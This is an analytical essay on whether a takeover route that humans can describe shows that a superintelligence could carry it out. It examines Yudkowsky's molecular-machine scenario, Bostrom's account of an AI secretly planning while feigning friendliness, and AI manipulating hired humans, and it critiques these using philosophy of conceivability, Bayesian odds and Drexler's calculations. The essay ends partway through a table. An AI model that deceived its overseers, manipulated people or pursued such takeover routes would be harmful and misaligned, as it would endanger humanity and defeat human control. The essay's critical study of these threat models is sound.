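# Does a takeover plan that humans can describe show that a superintelligence could carry it out?

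## The argument and the question it answers

A superintelligence is an AI system, so far hypothetical, that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. For about twenty years, some writers have argued that such a system could take control of the world from humanity, or kill everyone, if its goals gave it a reason to. This is usually called an AI takeover. Much of the dispute is about motive, meaning whether a superintelligence would want to do this and whether its builders could make sure that it didn't. Another part is about ability. A program in a data centre has no body and no army, so before it could win a conflict with humanity, it would have to gain control of a great deal of physical matter from inside a computer.

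Sceptics ask how a superintelligence would actually take over. Writers who take the danger seriously often reply with an outline of how a takeover might go, such as "hire people online, then build a new technology". They add that a superintelligence is smarter than whoever wrote the outline, so it could do this or something better. This added claim is easy to overlook, but the argument depends mostly on it, because sceptics want to know whether a real agent could follow the outline to its end.

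### Yudkowsky's route

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave this reply very bluntly in 2022, in a long numbered list of reasons to expect that the first very capable AI systems will kill everyone. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, which arranges much the same case into premises, cites the list as "AGI Ruin" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). In the list, Yudkowsky claims that a mind with enough cognitive power and a reasonable channel for influencing the outside world would have little trouble building up to overwhelming capabilities that do not depend on human infrastructure. He illustrates this with what he calls his "lower-bound model" of how such a mind would kill everyone if it had no wish to spare them.

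In Yudkowsky's model, the system gets access to the internet, orders biological material from commercial suppliers, and bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know the client is a machine to do some physical work with it. That work produces a first, crude molecular factory, a device that builds things at the scale of molecules. The factory then makes machines that copy themselves, spread across the planet and kill. Yudkowsky describes the steps from internet access to the factory in a single sentence.

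He picks molecular machines because he thinks people have already analysed in some detail what physics would let them do; his earlier writing cites calculations by the engineer Eric Drexler. He also recalls that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and says he hears this less often since AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. His 2025 book with Nate Soares contains a longer scenario, and *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the book's online supplement, still lists molecular machines among the things that a smarter-than-human AI may explore.

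Yudkowsky had described this route fourteen years before the list, in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008). He was answering a narrower objection there, that however fast a machine thinks, it can act only as fast as the human hands it hires. Signals in the brain are slow by the standards of physics, and he estimates that a brain could run a million times faster without breaking any physical law. Such a mind would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He then asks the reader to imagine a whole civilisation inside a box, able to touch the outside world only through very slow arms. Its members would put all their ingenuity into finding the quickest way to build faster arms. Yudkowsky says he does not know what that way would be, because he does not have eons to ponder each move as they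 would, but he offers "one imaginable fast pathway".

That pathway runs through nearly the same stages as the 2022 version, but it starts with a scientific breakthrough, the ability to design proteins for particular jobs, rather than with an internet connection. It ends with a mature molecular technology, whereas the 2022 version continues until everyone is dead. He suggests that getting from the breakthrough to the mature technology could "imaginably" take about a week.

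Yudkowsky hedged the example heavily in 2008. He begins by calling it risky to predict specifically how an unfriendly AI would do harm. One risk he names is the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a detailed story as more probable than a bare one, although every added detail can only lower the probability of the whole. If each of five stages had an 80 per cent chance of working once the previous ones had worked, all five would work about one time in three. After describing the five stages, he writes that the scenario is "strictly something I am thinking of". He then lists some ways a cleverer mind might improve on it and ends, "I do not know. I am not that smart."

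Of those hedges, only the warning about conjunctions bears on whether this chain would work at all. His admission that he is not that smart suggests that a superintelligence might do better, and it does not weaken the plan he describes. He notes that in a week at a millionfold speed he would have some 19,500 years to think of an improvement. He adds that an agent who finds one path blocked will choose another, so the failure of this particular chain would not trouble him much.

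By 2022 most of the hedging had gone, and the claim that a sufficiently powerful system "will not find it difficult" had replaced the word "imaginable". AlphaFold 2 may explain some of the added confidence, but predicting protein shapes is only part of the first stage of the 2008 pathway and has no bearing on the later stages.

The chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume also gives a reason for thinking that any route a human can write down will understate the danger. Yudkowsky says people imagine a superior machine in three ways: as a human genius, as a civilisation from the far future, or as a creature as far beyond us as we are beyond other species. He thinks the comparison between species is nearest to the truth, and illustrates it with a wolf that cannot understand how a gun works. But he admits that nobody can build a detailed story on that comparison, for the same reason that the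 wolf could not have predicted the gun. He therefore advises engineers to assume that a hostile AI has absolute power, because a design that would be unsafe under that assumption is a bad design. The assumption is a safety margin, like building a bridge for heavier lorries than anyone expects, rather than a forecast of what the machine could do.

### Does the argument need a route?

Yudkowsky also argues for the same conclusion without describing a route to takeover. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) describes a local friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can confidently predict that they will arrive. He thinks we can likewise expect a powerful mind to reach its target even if we cannot name the steps. The analogy is good but limited, because the passenger already knows that a road to the airport exists and that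 his friend has a car.

Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, brought the example to a much wider public when he retold it in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014), six years after the chapter came out. He also gives a more abstract account of a takeover, which *Superintelligence 8*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, summarises. A machine first helps its makers to improve it, then takes over its own improvement. It prepares a plan in secret while pretending to be nice, and finally acts openly. It may also acquire what Bostrom calls superpowers, such as hacking, social manipulation and technology research. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation.

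On that definition, a machine with the technology-research superpower is better at developing new technology than all of humanity's laboratories together, so it would be unsurprising if it got through the technical stages of a route. The dispute is then about whether great intelligence would bring such a power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review of the book the reading group quotes, doubts that it would. Bostrom had argued that a comparatively small gain in brain size and complexity gave humans their enormous physical power, and that a superintelligence would compare to us as we compare to a mouse. Davis replies that much larger gains in brain size came earlier in evolution and had no such effect, and he asks what follows if the machine compares to us as an elephant compares to a mouse.

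Yudkowsky had already argued the other side. People say that intelligence is no match for a gun, he writes, "as if guns had grown on trees". Humans had no great claws or teeth, and they beat the lions by inventing new ways to fight. This seems right about where human power came from, but it doesn't settle how quickly intelligence turns into power. One participant in the reading group pointed out that human intelligence has hardly changed in 20,000 years while human capabilities have grown enormously, and credited the growth to accumulated culture. If so, the human case strongly supports the idea that minds like ours can end up dominating a planet, but it is rather weak evidence that a better mind could do it in a week.

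In *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, which dates from 2014 or slightly earlier, MIRI reprinted the 2008 pathway as "one classic story" and asked readers for others, preferably ones that relied on technology ordinary scientists would expect within fifteen years. MIRI granted that much reasoning about takeover doesn't require a specific scenario, but it wanted scenarios because they would help with preparation and because "concrete, plausible pictures of doom" would probably motivate people more than abstract arguments.

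One reader dismissed the exercise as a request for scary stories and said that an analysis would have to begin with a couple of pages on the level of technology, the machine's energy and computing needs, and its motives. Another offered a parody set in 1920, in which an AI earns money by doing arithmetic over the telephone. No human with a slide rule can compete, so the AI ends up handling the finances of every big company and takes over the world. Machines did take over that arithmetic, but no takeover followed. This reader complained that such stories credit an AI with the power of some future product that people could have had without any AI. Others defended the exercise. One argued that casual readers get stuck on the abstract step and that an example helps them picture it, even if the details are not very probable; the rigour can come later. That is a fair reason to offer an illustration,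 but the illustration is not evidence that the plan would work.

### Three things a reader might conclude

Three terms help distinguish imagining a takeover from carrying one out. A detailed version of a route specifies every step well enough for someone to carry it out. A plan is feasible if physics permits it and the agent can achieve it with the resources and time it actually has, against the opponents it faces. A lower bound is a level that someone claims a thing meets or exceeds.

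Engineers often use lower bounds, which claim less than exact figures but can still be hard to justify. Yudkowsky discusses a bridge that will hold vehicles of at least 30 tons. The engineer need not know the exact load at which it fails, but Yudkowsky adds that asserting even this vaguer statement rigorously "may require much of the same theoretical understanding" as an exact calculation would.

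Yudkowsky's 2022 passage contains three different lower bounds. The first is on what molecular machines could do, which is a matter of physics. The second is his own outline, which he calls a lower-bound model and which sets a minimum for what an agent could come up with. The third is on how the conflict would end, since he says that losing to a superintelligence looks at least as deadly as everyone dropping dead in the same second. Someone reading quickly may take support for one of these as support for all three.

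A reader of the passage might come away with any of three beliefs. The weakest is that the machine could think of this route, which is hard to dispute because the route has been in print since 2008 and a program that can search the web could find it.

A reader might also believe that the machine could carry out the route. That is true only if a detailed, feasible version of the route exists and the machine finds it. The feasibility premise is the assumption that a described route has such a version, and it is unstated in the passage.

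The boldest belief is that carrying out the plan would make the machine win, since it could complete the plan without defeating humanity. One commenter on the MIRI request gave the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that reportedly ruined about a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. He observed that doing that damage was a long way from being able to run the Iranian nuclear programme. The outcome also depends on rivals. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky imagines two AIs racing for molecular technology, one six hours ahead of the other. The leader wins only if it can use those hours to disable the other's work.

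All three beliefs concern what the machine could do. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* treats ability and motive separately, with one premise about whether systems could kill all humans and others about whether they would want to. It also cautions that people who expect disaster have updated on many lines of evidence rather than relying on a crisp deduction. A takeover route is at most one of those lines, so a flaw in it would not undermine the others.

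Critics make three objections to inferring that a plan would work from the fact that people can describe it. First, a plan that people can describe may not be feasible. Second, a summary hides the obstacles, which lie in the details it leaves out. Third, a described plan sets a bound on what an agent can imagine, not on what physics allows.

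## Whether the inference is valid

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. If a human can describe a takeover plan, it doesn't follow that a smarter agent can carry it out, because describing something and doing it are different abilities. The argument needs extra premises to connect them. It can look valid without them because the word "can" appears in both the premise and the conclusion.

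### The argument in numbered steps

The part about describing needs only two premises.

1. A superintelligence can do every cognitive task that a human can do.
2. Describing the route is a cognitive task, and a human has done it.
3. Therefore, a superintelligence can describe the route.

If humans can outline a takeover plan, it is valid to infer that a superintelligence could outline one too. A superintelligence is usually defined as better than humans at *nearly* every cognitive task, so writing outlines could be an exception, but it would be an odd one. Concluding that a superintelligence could carry out the plan requires two more premises.

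4. The route has a detailed version that the superintelligence could carry out, given its resources, its time and its opponents.
5. The superintelligence would find that version before it was too late.
6. Therefore, a superintelligence can carry out the route.

Premise 4 is the feasibility premise, while intelligence matters mainly for premise 5. A thief may be physically able to make the short series of turns that opens a combination safe, but still fail because he doesn't know the numbers. A cleverer thief may find them sooner. But if the "safe" is a solid block of steel with a dial glued to the front, cleverness won't help, because there is no combination to find. Similarly, greater intelligence makes a machine likelier to find a workable version of a route if one exists. It may also make more routes workable, since a clever machine can earn money or invent a tool along the way, but those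 steps must also be feasible.

Without the feasibility premise, the argument is invalid, because premises 1 to 3 can all be true while the conclusion is false. For example, a human can describe building a very fast ship and reaching the nearest star beyond the Sun in one afternoon. A superintelligence could describe the ship far better, but it could not make the trip, because the star is more than four light years away and nothing travels faster than light.

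A second counterexample involves two enemy superintelligences, each of which can describe a plan for defeating the other. If describing a plan were enough to make it feasible, each could reliably defeat the other, which is impossible. Describing a plan is therefore not enough, even for an agent smarter than any human.

Few people who worry about takeover would defend the argument without the missing premise, premise 4. Yudkowsky, for example, chose molecular machines because he thinks calculations from physics support that premise. An invalid argument can also have a true conclusion. Premise 4 may be true even though the argument omits it, but its defenders have to supply evidence for it.

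A plan that humans can describe sets a lower bound on what a superintelligence can imagine, not on what it can do. The phrase "at least this" makes the difference easy to miss. Someone who clears a two-metre bar proves that people can jump at least two metres, but someone who imagines clearing a ten-metre bar proves only that people can imagine it. A person with a better imagination could picture a twenty-metre bar without being able to jump any higher. A superintelligence can think of everything we can, but that includes perpetual motion machines and afternoon trips to the stars. We can't infer that a particular idea would work from the fact that a superintelligence has more ideas than we do.

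Even if a human could carry out a plan, rather than only describe it, it would not follow that a superintelligence could. Consider a woman who rents a workshop. She views the building, shows her passport, signs an enforceable lease, pays a deposit and waits six weeks for the keys. A program might beat her at every intellectual task and still have no passport, no bank account, no legal standing to sign a contract and no hands to turn the key. It may not have six weeks either, if its operators are likely to notice what it is doing. It follows only that an agent at least as clever as she is can do what she does if it also has her body, money, legal standing and time, or adequate substitutes for them.

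One reply is that the machine can hire a person to act for it. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* describes people who do physical work for an AI as its actuators, the parts through which it moves things, and says it can manipulate them into doing what they would not want to do if they thought about it. This is a good reply for errands, because people sign leases and accept parcels for clients they have never met, and a hired person has her own hands and passport. But the machine still needs money to pay her and enough time before somebody asks questions.

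The reply covers much less of a whole takeover route. "A human can do it" is true of ordering materials and renting rooms because humans do these things every day. But nobody has built the molecular factory that Yudkowsky's route depends on, and no person or group has taken over the world. For those steps, the machine would need an ability that no human has shown, so it could not get that ability by hiring people.

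### The same plan in two chess positions

The details missing from a plan can be too important to assume that a clever agent will fill them in later. A chess position with three pieces shows this. White has a king on e5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has only a king, on e7. White's plan is to lead the pawn to the eighth rank, the far edge of the board, where it becomes a queen. A king and queen can always checkmate a lone king.

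The two kings face each other with one empty square between them. Kings may never stand on neighbouring squares, so each blocks the other's way forward, and whoever has to move must give way. If it is Black's turn, Black's king has to step sideways or back, and White's king then advances to d6, e6 or f6, whichever Black has left open. From any of those squares it can escort the pawn to the end of the board whatever Black does, so White wins.

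Suppose instead that it is White's turn. White's king stands in front of its own pawn, so the pawn can't move and the king must. If it goes to d5, Black's king goes to d7 and faces it again. White pushes the pawn to e5, and Black's king returns to e7. The pawn advances to e6, and Black's king moves straight back to e8. White's king goes to d6 and Black's to d8. The pawn then reaches e7 with check, and Black's king steps in front of it on e8. White can now protect the pawn only by moving the king to e6, but that leaves Black with no legal move and not in check, so the game is drawn by stalemate. White's other tries also fail against correct defence.

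In both cases White has the same pieces on the same squares and the same one-line plan. A person who heard only the plan could not tell which case it was, because the plan leaves out whose turn it is, which decides the result. The result when both sides play perfectly, which game theorists call the position's minimax value, does not depend on the players' skill. Computers have calculated this value for every position with six or fewer pieces by working backwards from finished games. A superintelligence playing White would win in the first case, but in the second it could not force a win against a defender who knew the right moves.

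Real defenders, however, don't always know the right moves. In the line above, Black has to find five of them in a row. Only one of Black's six legal moves holds the draw on the first of these turns, then one of five, one of four, and one of two on each of the last two. A defender who moved at random would survive about once in 480 games. A competent player would do far better, but one who found each saving move 95 per cent of the time would still lose nearly a quarter of such games.

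There is good evidence that people make such mistakes. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) examined chess positions with six or fewer pieces, drawn from about 200 million amateur games on an internet server and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They discarded positions that the player to move had already lost, which left 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 by top players. They counted a move as a blunder if it threw away a win or a draw that perfect play would have kept. Amateurs blundered often, and even the best players in the world did so at a non-trivial rate. The amateur games allowed each side only three minutes, so haste accounts for some of the amateurs' errors.

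The study's main result was that the difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's skill or the time left on the clock. When only one move was safe, players blundered more often as the number of bad moves grew. This helps the takeover argument more than the mere fact that humans make mistakes, because an attacker who can choose the defender's problems can gain a good deal even against a strong defender. Anderson and colleagues describe a version of this called speculative play, in which a player with several equally sound moves picks the one that gives the opponent the most chances to go wrong. A superintelligence playing White would presumably do this very well.

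So the reply shows that a plan can succeed even when correct defence would stop it. How likely that is depends on how often these particular defenders would err, which nobody can learn from the plan without studying the people and institutions involved. In some ways the odds look worse for humanity than for a chess player, since the defenders might not know they were under attack. But they would also have options that a chess player lacks, such as switching off the computer. The reply applies only to obstacles that depend on somebody's decision, because no defender's mistake could make a molecular device work if it falls apart at room temperature.

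### From conceiving to possibility

Philosophers have long argued about a closely related inference, from "this is conceivable" to "this is possible". Roughly, something is conceivable if a person can imagine or describe it without apparent contradiction. Menzies writes in *Possibility and Conceivability* that Descartes, Berkeley and Hume all took conceivability as the mark of possibility, and that many philosophers have since rejected the connection.

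Hume's version of the inference is the most quoted. In a passage of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* reprints, he calls it an established maxim that "nothing we imagine is absolutely impossible". He reasons that a mountain made of gold could exist because people can picture one. Nobody can picture a mountain without a valley, and he takes this to be why people count it as impossible. Even if Hume is right, the maxim shows only that a takeover route is possible in the same sense as a golden mountain, which involves no contradiction but which nobody has enough gold to build.

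Later writers asked for more than a clear idea. In "Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?" (1993), Stephen Yablo proposed that a person conceives of something, in the sense that counts as evidence of possibility, when she can imagine a world, "complete in every respect", that she takes to make it true. To conceive of a golden mountain, she has to imagine a situation that contains one, in a world where everything else fits with it, rather than just repeat the words "golden mountain" to herself.

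In "Modal Epistemology" (1998), Peter van Inwagen used Yablo's standard to argue that people know much less about what is possible than philosophers suppose. One of his examples is a naturally purple cow, which most philosophers would immediately say is possible. Van Inwagen thinks that to imagine a world with such a cow in any useful sense, they would have to consider whether there is a purple pigment that a cow's body could produce, and whether genes for making it and putting it in the coat would fit into DNA that was still cow DNA. If they haven't, he thinks they have no reason to believe that a purple cow is possible.

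Van Inwagen's other main example is transparent iron, which is closer to a takeover route because it concerns a technology. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri quote the passage at length in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*. A person pictures a Nobel Prize ceremony. The winner thanks those who supported his long search for transparent iron and holds up something that looks like a lump of glass, and the crowd cheers. Van Inwagen says this person has imagined a world, but neither one that contains transparent iron nor one that lacks it. To imagine transparent iron, she would have to imagine its structure at the level of detail physicists use when they try to explain superconductivity. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) explains that the same scene would fit a joke by a group of scientists or a conspiracy to fool the public.

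Being able to imagine a takeover may not show that it is possible. A reader can vividly picture a hired technician mixing the contents of several parcels and watching the first molecular factory start to work. But the same scene is equally consistent with the tube holding a useless sludge that the technician wrongly believes has worked. The scene can't settle which of these the reader has imagined, because the difference lies in chemistry that the scene leaves out.

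Van Inwagen also suggests why people make this mistake. A contradiction in a description reliably shows that the thing described is impossible, and he thinks philosophers slide from there to the idea that the absence of a contradiction reliably shows that it is possible. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* gives his comparison with a map that marks some islands as uninhabitable and none as habitable, and whose makers do not claim to have marked every uninhabitable one. A traveller can trust the mark where it appears, but he can't conclude that an unmarked island will support him, since the mapmakers may never have landed there.

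His scepticism is moderate. He accepts that people know many everyday possibilities, for instance that a table could have stood two feet to the left, and that whatever actually exists is possible. He also accepts what follows from this knowledge and facts about how the world is made. He doubts judgements about remote possibilities, which he compares to prescientific judgements about the distances of the heavenly bodies. People could reliably judge how far away nearby things were, and this made them confident about the heavenly bodies too, but they were badly wrong.

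Several philosophers think van Inwagen's standard is too strict. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* discusses an objection from Heimir Geirsson, who says we know a record player could be free of background noise although hardly anyone can describe the technology. We also know that Kennedy could have died of natural causes, without working out whom his widow would have married. If people had to supply every detail, they would not even know that the table could have stood somewhere else, because nobody can list its molecules. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri object that van Inwagen's argument relies on possible worlds, and they find it far from obvious that there are any. But they think a weaker claim survives and is enough to support the lesson about method he wanted to draw. *Van Inwagen's modal skepticism* (Hawke 2011) defends a version of his scepticism.

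*Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* takes a position in between, which seems the most useful one here. It allows a person to leave a detail open when the case resembles known ones closely enough to suggest that the detail could be filled in. The paper treats the table case as beyond doubt and dismisses the demand for details about Kennedy's widow, but it treats the silent record player as mildly puzzling and the cow as uncertain. The details of a takeover route can be sorted in the same way. Nobody needs to know which courier delivers the parcel, because couriers deliver parcels all the time. But if the route depends on the first machine of a new kind, the omitted details could make the plan fail, and someone who leaves them open needs to show that the machine resembles things that already work.

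In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, David Chalmers calls a hypothesis *prima facie* conceivable for a person if she cannot rule it out by reasoning alone when she first considers it, and ideally conceivable if even perfect reasoning could not rule it out. *Prima facie* conceivability therefore depends on the person's limits, and a smarter mind might rule out what she cannot. For example, Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved or refuted it. A person can *prima facie* conceive that it is true and also that it is false, although one of these is impossible.

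If humans find no flaw in a takeover plan, that shows only that the plan looks workable at first glance. A superintelligence would think of more plans than we can, but it would also see flaws that we miss and reject some of ours. This counts against the inference that it could do at least what we can describe. A superintelligence that read Yudkowsky's outline might see at once that the plan was hopeless. Yudkowsky would answer that it would then choose another plan, and it might, but the plan he described is not evidence that another would work.

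### Which kind of possibility a takeover needs

The philosophers in this debate are mostly concerned with metaphysical possibility, which is a very broad kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* gives a traditional definition: something is metaphysically possible if it is true in at least one possible world, meaning one of the ways reality as a whole might have been. On many accounts, some of those worlds have different laws of nature. Even Chalmers, who defends a link between conceivability and metaphysical possibility, finds it very implausible that everything conceivable is physically possible.

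A takeover would have to happen in the actual world, so it requires a much narrower kind of possibility. *The Epistemology of Modality* separates several kinds by example. The claim that no material object can outrun light is about physical possibility. The claim that nobody can get from Rome to New York in less than three hours is about technological possibility, and it could become false if somebody built a faster aircraft. Whether Lisa can fit both a beach umbrella and a beach chair into the boot of her car is a practical matter that depends on her car and her umbrella.

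Logical possibility is the weakest kind, since it requires only that a description not contradict itself. Anything practically possible is also physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically possible, but the reverse is not true in either case. To be feasible, a takeover plan has to be practically possible for a particular machine in its circumstances.

A superintelligence might invent a great deal and so change what is technologically possible. But it can't change what physics permits, and it can loosen practical limits only by working within them. For example, it may need a laboratory to design a better one, and it would have to get the first one with what it already has. A physicist's calculation can therefore support the feasibility premise without establishing it. The calculation can show that a molecular factory would work once built, and so is physically possible,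 but not that a machine that starts with an internet connection could build one.

Van Inwagen's doubts matter here even though almost no one denies that a takeover is metaphysically possible. If an outline has too little detail to show that transparent iron is metaphysically possible, a similar outline can hardly show that a particular agent could make it in the actual world by next year.

### How much a surviving description is worth

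A weaker version of the argument avoids all these objections. It claims only that when experts have examined a route and found no fatal flaw, this is evidence, though not proof, that the route is feasible. Such a route could then be one of the many lines of evidence that *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* appeals to.

Adding numbers to Van Inwagen's map shows how such evidence works. Suppose only 10 of 100 islands are habitable, so a randomly chosen island has a 10 per cent chance of being habitable. If the mapmakers have found and marked 45 of the 90 uninhabitable islands, 55 remain unmarked, and each of those has an 18 per cent chance. If they have marked 85, only 15 remain unmarked, and the chance rises to 67 per cent. The traveller sees an unmarked island in both cases, but how much it should encourage him depends on how many of the uninhabitable islands the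 mapmakers found.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds. Write F for "the route is feasible" and S for "the route survives scrutiny". Then

odds of F after S = odds of F before × P(S if F) ÷ P(S if not F).

The last fraction compares how often feasible and infeasible routes survive expert review. If experts pass nearly everything, the fraction is close to 1 and survival is almost no evidence that a route is feasible. The table assumes that 90 per cent of feasible routes survive, since experts sometimes reject feasible ones. Its figures are illustrative and are not estimates for any actual route.

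| Infeasible routes that survive scrutiny | Chance of feasibility, starting from 1% | Chance of feasibility, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1% | 11% |
| 20% | 4.3% | 33% |
| 5% | 15% | 67% |
| 1% | 48% | 91% |

A published takeover outline probably fits a row near the top. An expert can reject a one-sentence outline only if it contradicts something she knows, because it omits the details that would show most bad plans to be unworkable. The writers have a good reason to leave them out, since a detailed plan that worked would be dangerous to publish, but this also means that the public never gets to criticize the detailed version. Many experts will not have looked at the outline at all, and their silence shouldn't count as scrutiny.

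More detail would make a plan's survival under criticism more informative, but a detailed version starts with a lower probability than the outline it came from, as Yudkowsky's own warning about conjunctions implies. If the detailed version then survives a serious attempt to find a flaw, its probability can rise a long way. The outline's probability rises too, because a route is feasible if any detailed version of it is.

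If a route that survives criticism raises the estimated chance of takeover, a route that critics refute must lower it at least slightly. Someone who answers every refutation with "the machine would simply do something else" can't also treat each surviving route as important support. The size of the two effects depends on how many separate routes there are and how much they have in common, but neither can be zero while the other is large.

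Experts can judge some steps in a takeover route more reliably than others. Engineers can often calculate whether a structure would hold together, and a purchasing manager knows from long experience whether a supplier would accept an order. Experts have no comparable record to draw on for building the first machine of its kind in secret, so an expert may find nothing wrong with that step only because she has nothing to compare it with.

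## What physical calculation can and cannot establish

Defenders of Yudkowsky's route can reply that it is more than imagined, because Drexler's calculations support its most exotic step. An engineer can likewise learn something about an unbuilt bridge by calculating what load a beam will bear.

The strength of this reply depends on what was calculated. A calculation might show that a molecular factory could exist, that people could build one starting with the tools they have now, or that a particular AI system could build one in time. Almost all the published calculations concern whether such a factory could exist.

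### Exploratory engineering

Drexler's method, exploratory engineering, uses known physics to calculate what future machines could do, without showing how to build them now. Nesov, in *Exploratory Engineering*, compares it with the early phase of ordinary design, when engineers settle on a general concept. Exploratory engineering produces knowledge of what some later factory could make, rather than a product.

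The method lets a designer use only mature science and requires generous margins for error. *Theoretical Applied Science*, which describes the method under another name, excludes wormholes because the theory behind them is too new. It also excludes good long-range weather forecasts, because those would take a scientific discovery rather than better engineering. The standard example of success is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who published calculations about reaching space by rocket in 1903, half a century before anyone launched a satellite.

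Drexler's main work of this kind is *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. It is about mechanosynthesis, the building of structures by mechanically moving atoms or molecules into place. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares use LEGO to explain how this differs from other ways of building molecules. Ordinary chemistry is like shaking a bag of bricks and keeping whatever sticks together. A ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins from genetic instructions, is like a pair of hands joining ready-made sets. Mechanosynthesis would put each brick where the builder wanted it.

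The designs in the book are deliberately conservative. Drexler describes computers made of sliding diamond rods, for example, because rods were easier to analyse than electronics at that scale in 1992. If the rods are good enough, a better design can only improve on them. Even so, the claimed performance is very high. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy lists computers that carry out 10^16 instructions per second per watt, and production systems that double their capital stock in under 10^4 seconds (less than three hours).

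Later theoretical designs mostly improved on these figures. Four years after the book, Drexler and Ralph Merkle analysed a computer that would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation, although they were less careful about margins. *Nanosystems* roughly sketches a manipulator arm that would take millions of atoms, and a later atom-by-atom sketch of a similar machine needed 2,596. This suggests that Drexler's margins were real. But the later designs were also only calculated, so their better figures don't test either the old designs or the new ones.

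The inputs to a physical calculation also vary in reliability. According to the Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, Drexler argued from the known laws of physics and from extrapolations of known chemistry. The laws hold for every molecule, but the extrapolations are riskier because two molecules may react in a way that nobody expected.

### Cells as an existence proof

Defenders can also point to an existence proof, an actual example which shows that a kind of thing is possible. Every living cell is one for self-copying molecular machinery. Algae are about a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) wide, run on sunlight and copy themselves. Many strains double their numbers in ten to twenty hours, and one recently developed strain takes a little over two hours. Inside nerve cells, a protein called kinesin carries cargo along fibres at up to 200 steps a second. Tiny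 self-copying factories therefore don't break a law of nature, as the afternoon trip to the nearest star would.

The physicist Richard Feynman made this kind of argument in 1959. He estimated that all the books ever written contained about 10^15 bits of information and that, at 100 atoms per bit, they would fit into a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. He knew that this density was possible because DNA uses only about 50 atoms per bit. Yudkowsky and Soares compare his cube with the storage element of a two-terabyte memory card, which is 0.6 millimetres on a side. It holds one fifty-seventh as much information in about a hundred times the volume, so its density is some 6,000 times lower. More than sixty years of work by a huge industry has brought storage much closer to Feynman's density but has not reached it, and his calculation did not indicate how long that would take.

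Yudkowsky and Soares treat biology as a lower bound on what physics allows and explain why the real limit should be much higher. Evolution works by small changes, nearly all of which have to be useful when they appear. A mutation that gives a 3 per cent advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Evolution also builds mostly with proteins, because loosely held molecules are easier to modify by accident. The forces that hold proteins in their folded shapes are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Human engineers work under neither constraint, and their aircraft carry loads ten thousand times heavier than any bird can.

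This is a good argument that engineers can beat biology at particular tasks. But machines that are stronger or faster than living things, such as aircraft, don't copy themselves as living things do, and living things are soft and full of water. Drexler's machines would have to be hard and also copy themselves, or at least come from factories that could build more factories. Each property exists in nature, but we have no natural example of something with both.

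Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nature has no arm that places single atoms because such an arm is useless until it is complete. Evolution would therefore hardly ever produce one, even if an engineer could easily make it. This explains why the lack of a natural example is weak evidence that such an arm is impossible. But without a natural example, the case for the arm has to rest on calculation.

Cells are also poor evidence about how to make the first machine of a new kind, because every cell comes from an earlier cell. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of a review of the US government's nanotechnology programme, describes how a bacterial ribosome can assemble itself in a test tube from about 55 proteins and several strands of RNA. Other ribosomes had to make those proteins first. Defenders reply that ribosomes already exist and an AI could use them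 to make its first tools. That is a reasonable place to start, but it doesn't explain how to get from proteins to diamond.

### Freitas's artificial red blood cell

Robert Freitas, who writes about medical uses of molecular machines, applied Drexler's method to a single device. *Respirocytes* (Freitas 2002) describes an artificial red blood cell, a hollow sphere one micron across made of flawless diamond or sapphire. It has separate tanks for oxygen, carbon dioxide and ballast water, and stores the gases at 1,000 atmospheres. A full oxygen tank holds 1.51 billion molecules.

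His best-known result is that the device would deliver 236 times as much oxygen per unit volume as a natural red cell. Most of that figure follows from the gas law taught in schools. Suppose the 1.51 billion molecules had the whole sphere to themselves, at body temperature, as an ordinary gas. Their pressure would be

P = NkT ÷ V,

where N is the number of molecules, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is 310 kelvin and V is the volume of the sphere, 5.24 × 10^-19 cubic metres. This comes to about 122 atmospheres. It is well below 1,000 because the oxygen tank fills only part of the sphere, and because gas at such a pressure is so crowded that it resists further squeezing. Freitas puts the oxygen in a natural red cell at the equivalent of 0.51 atmospheres, and 122 divided by 0.51 is about 239, very close to his figure.

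He adds that a natural cell can release only 0.13 of its 0.51 atmospheres to the tissues, while his device could release everything, so the device would deliver about 940 times as much. The figure of 236 therefore seems to compare how much the cell and the device store, and by his own numbers it understates the difference in how much they deliver.

The same inputs can be used to calculate how long a person could go without breathing. Freitas thinks the largest safe dose would be about a litre of fluid containing 954 trillion devices. These would hold about 57 litres of oxygen, measured at room temperature and pressure. A resting adult uses roughly a quarter of a litre a minute, so the supply would last 3.8 hours, which matches Freitas's figure.

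The arithmetic is sound, then, but its inputs don't all have the same standing.

| Input | Freitas's figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen in a natural red cell | 0.51 atm stored, 0.13 atm deliverable | Measurement |
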